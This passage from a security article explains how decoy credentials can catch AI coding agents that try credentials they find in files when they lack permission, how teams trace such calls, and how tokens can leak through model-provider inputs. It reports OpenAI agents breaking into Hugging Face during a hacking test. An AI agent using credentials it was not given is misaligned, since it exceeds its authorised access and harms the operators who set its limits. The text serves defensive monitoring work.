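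### When the company's own agent tries one

Agents make accidental use of decoy tokens more likely than human staff do. A coding agent routinely reads settings files, and if it lacks permission for a step, it may look for another credential and try it. If that credential is a decoy, the alarm isn't really false, because the agent used a credential it wasn't authorized to use and might use a real one next time.

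The security team should first search the agents' logs for the decoy, comparing hashes because harnesses should not store tokens in full. If an agent's log contains a call with the decoy at the time of the alarm, that agent tried to use the decoy. The team can pause the agent and trace what led to the call, which may be a hidden instruction, a vague task or a missing permission. If no agent's log contains the call, the team should assume that a stranger has read the place where the decoy was stored.

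When an agent reads a file containing a decoy token, the harness sends the file's contents to the model provider in the next input, even if the agent never uses the token. If the decoy triggers an alarm three weeks later, it may have leaked from the provider rather than the build server. A record of which sessions opened the file lets the team consider both possibilities.

Telling the agents which keys are decoys would also reveal the list to anyone who steals a transcript. A simpler instruction is that an agent may use only the credentials that its harness supplies. Operators can then also use the decoys to test whether the agent follows that instruction.

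OpenAI named deception-based tripwires among its fixes after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Decoys suit agents that try whatever credentials they find. But these agents were taking part in a hacking test, where the task could require trying a password they had found. For such tests, the decoys have to sit outside the test environment, for example among the package service's secrets, where no task should lead an agent.
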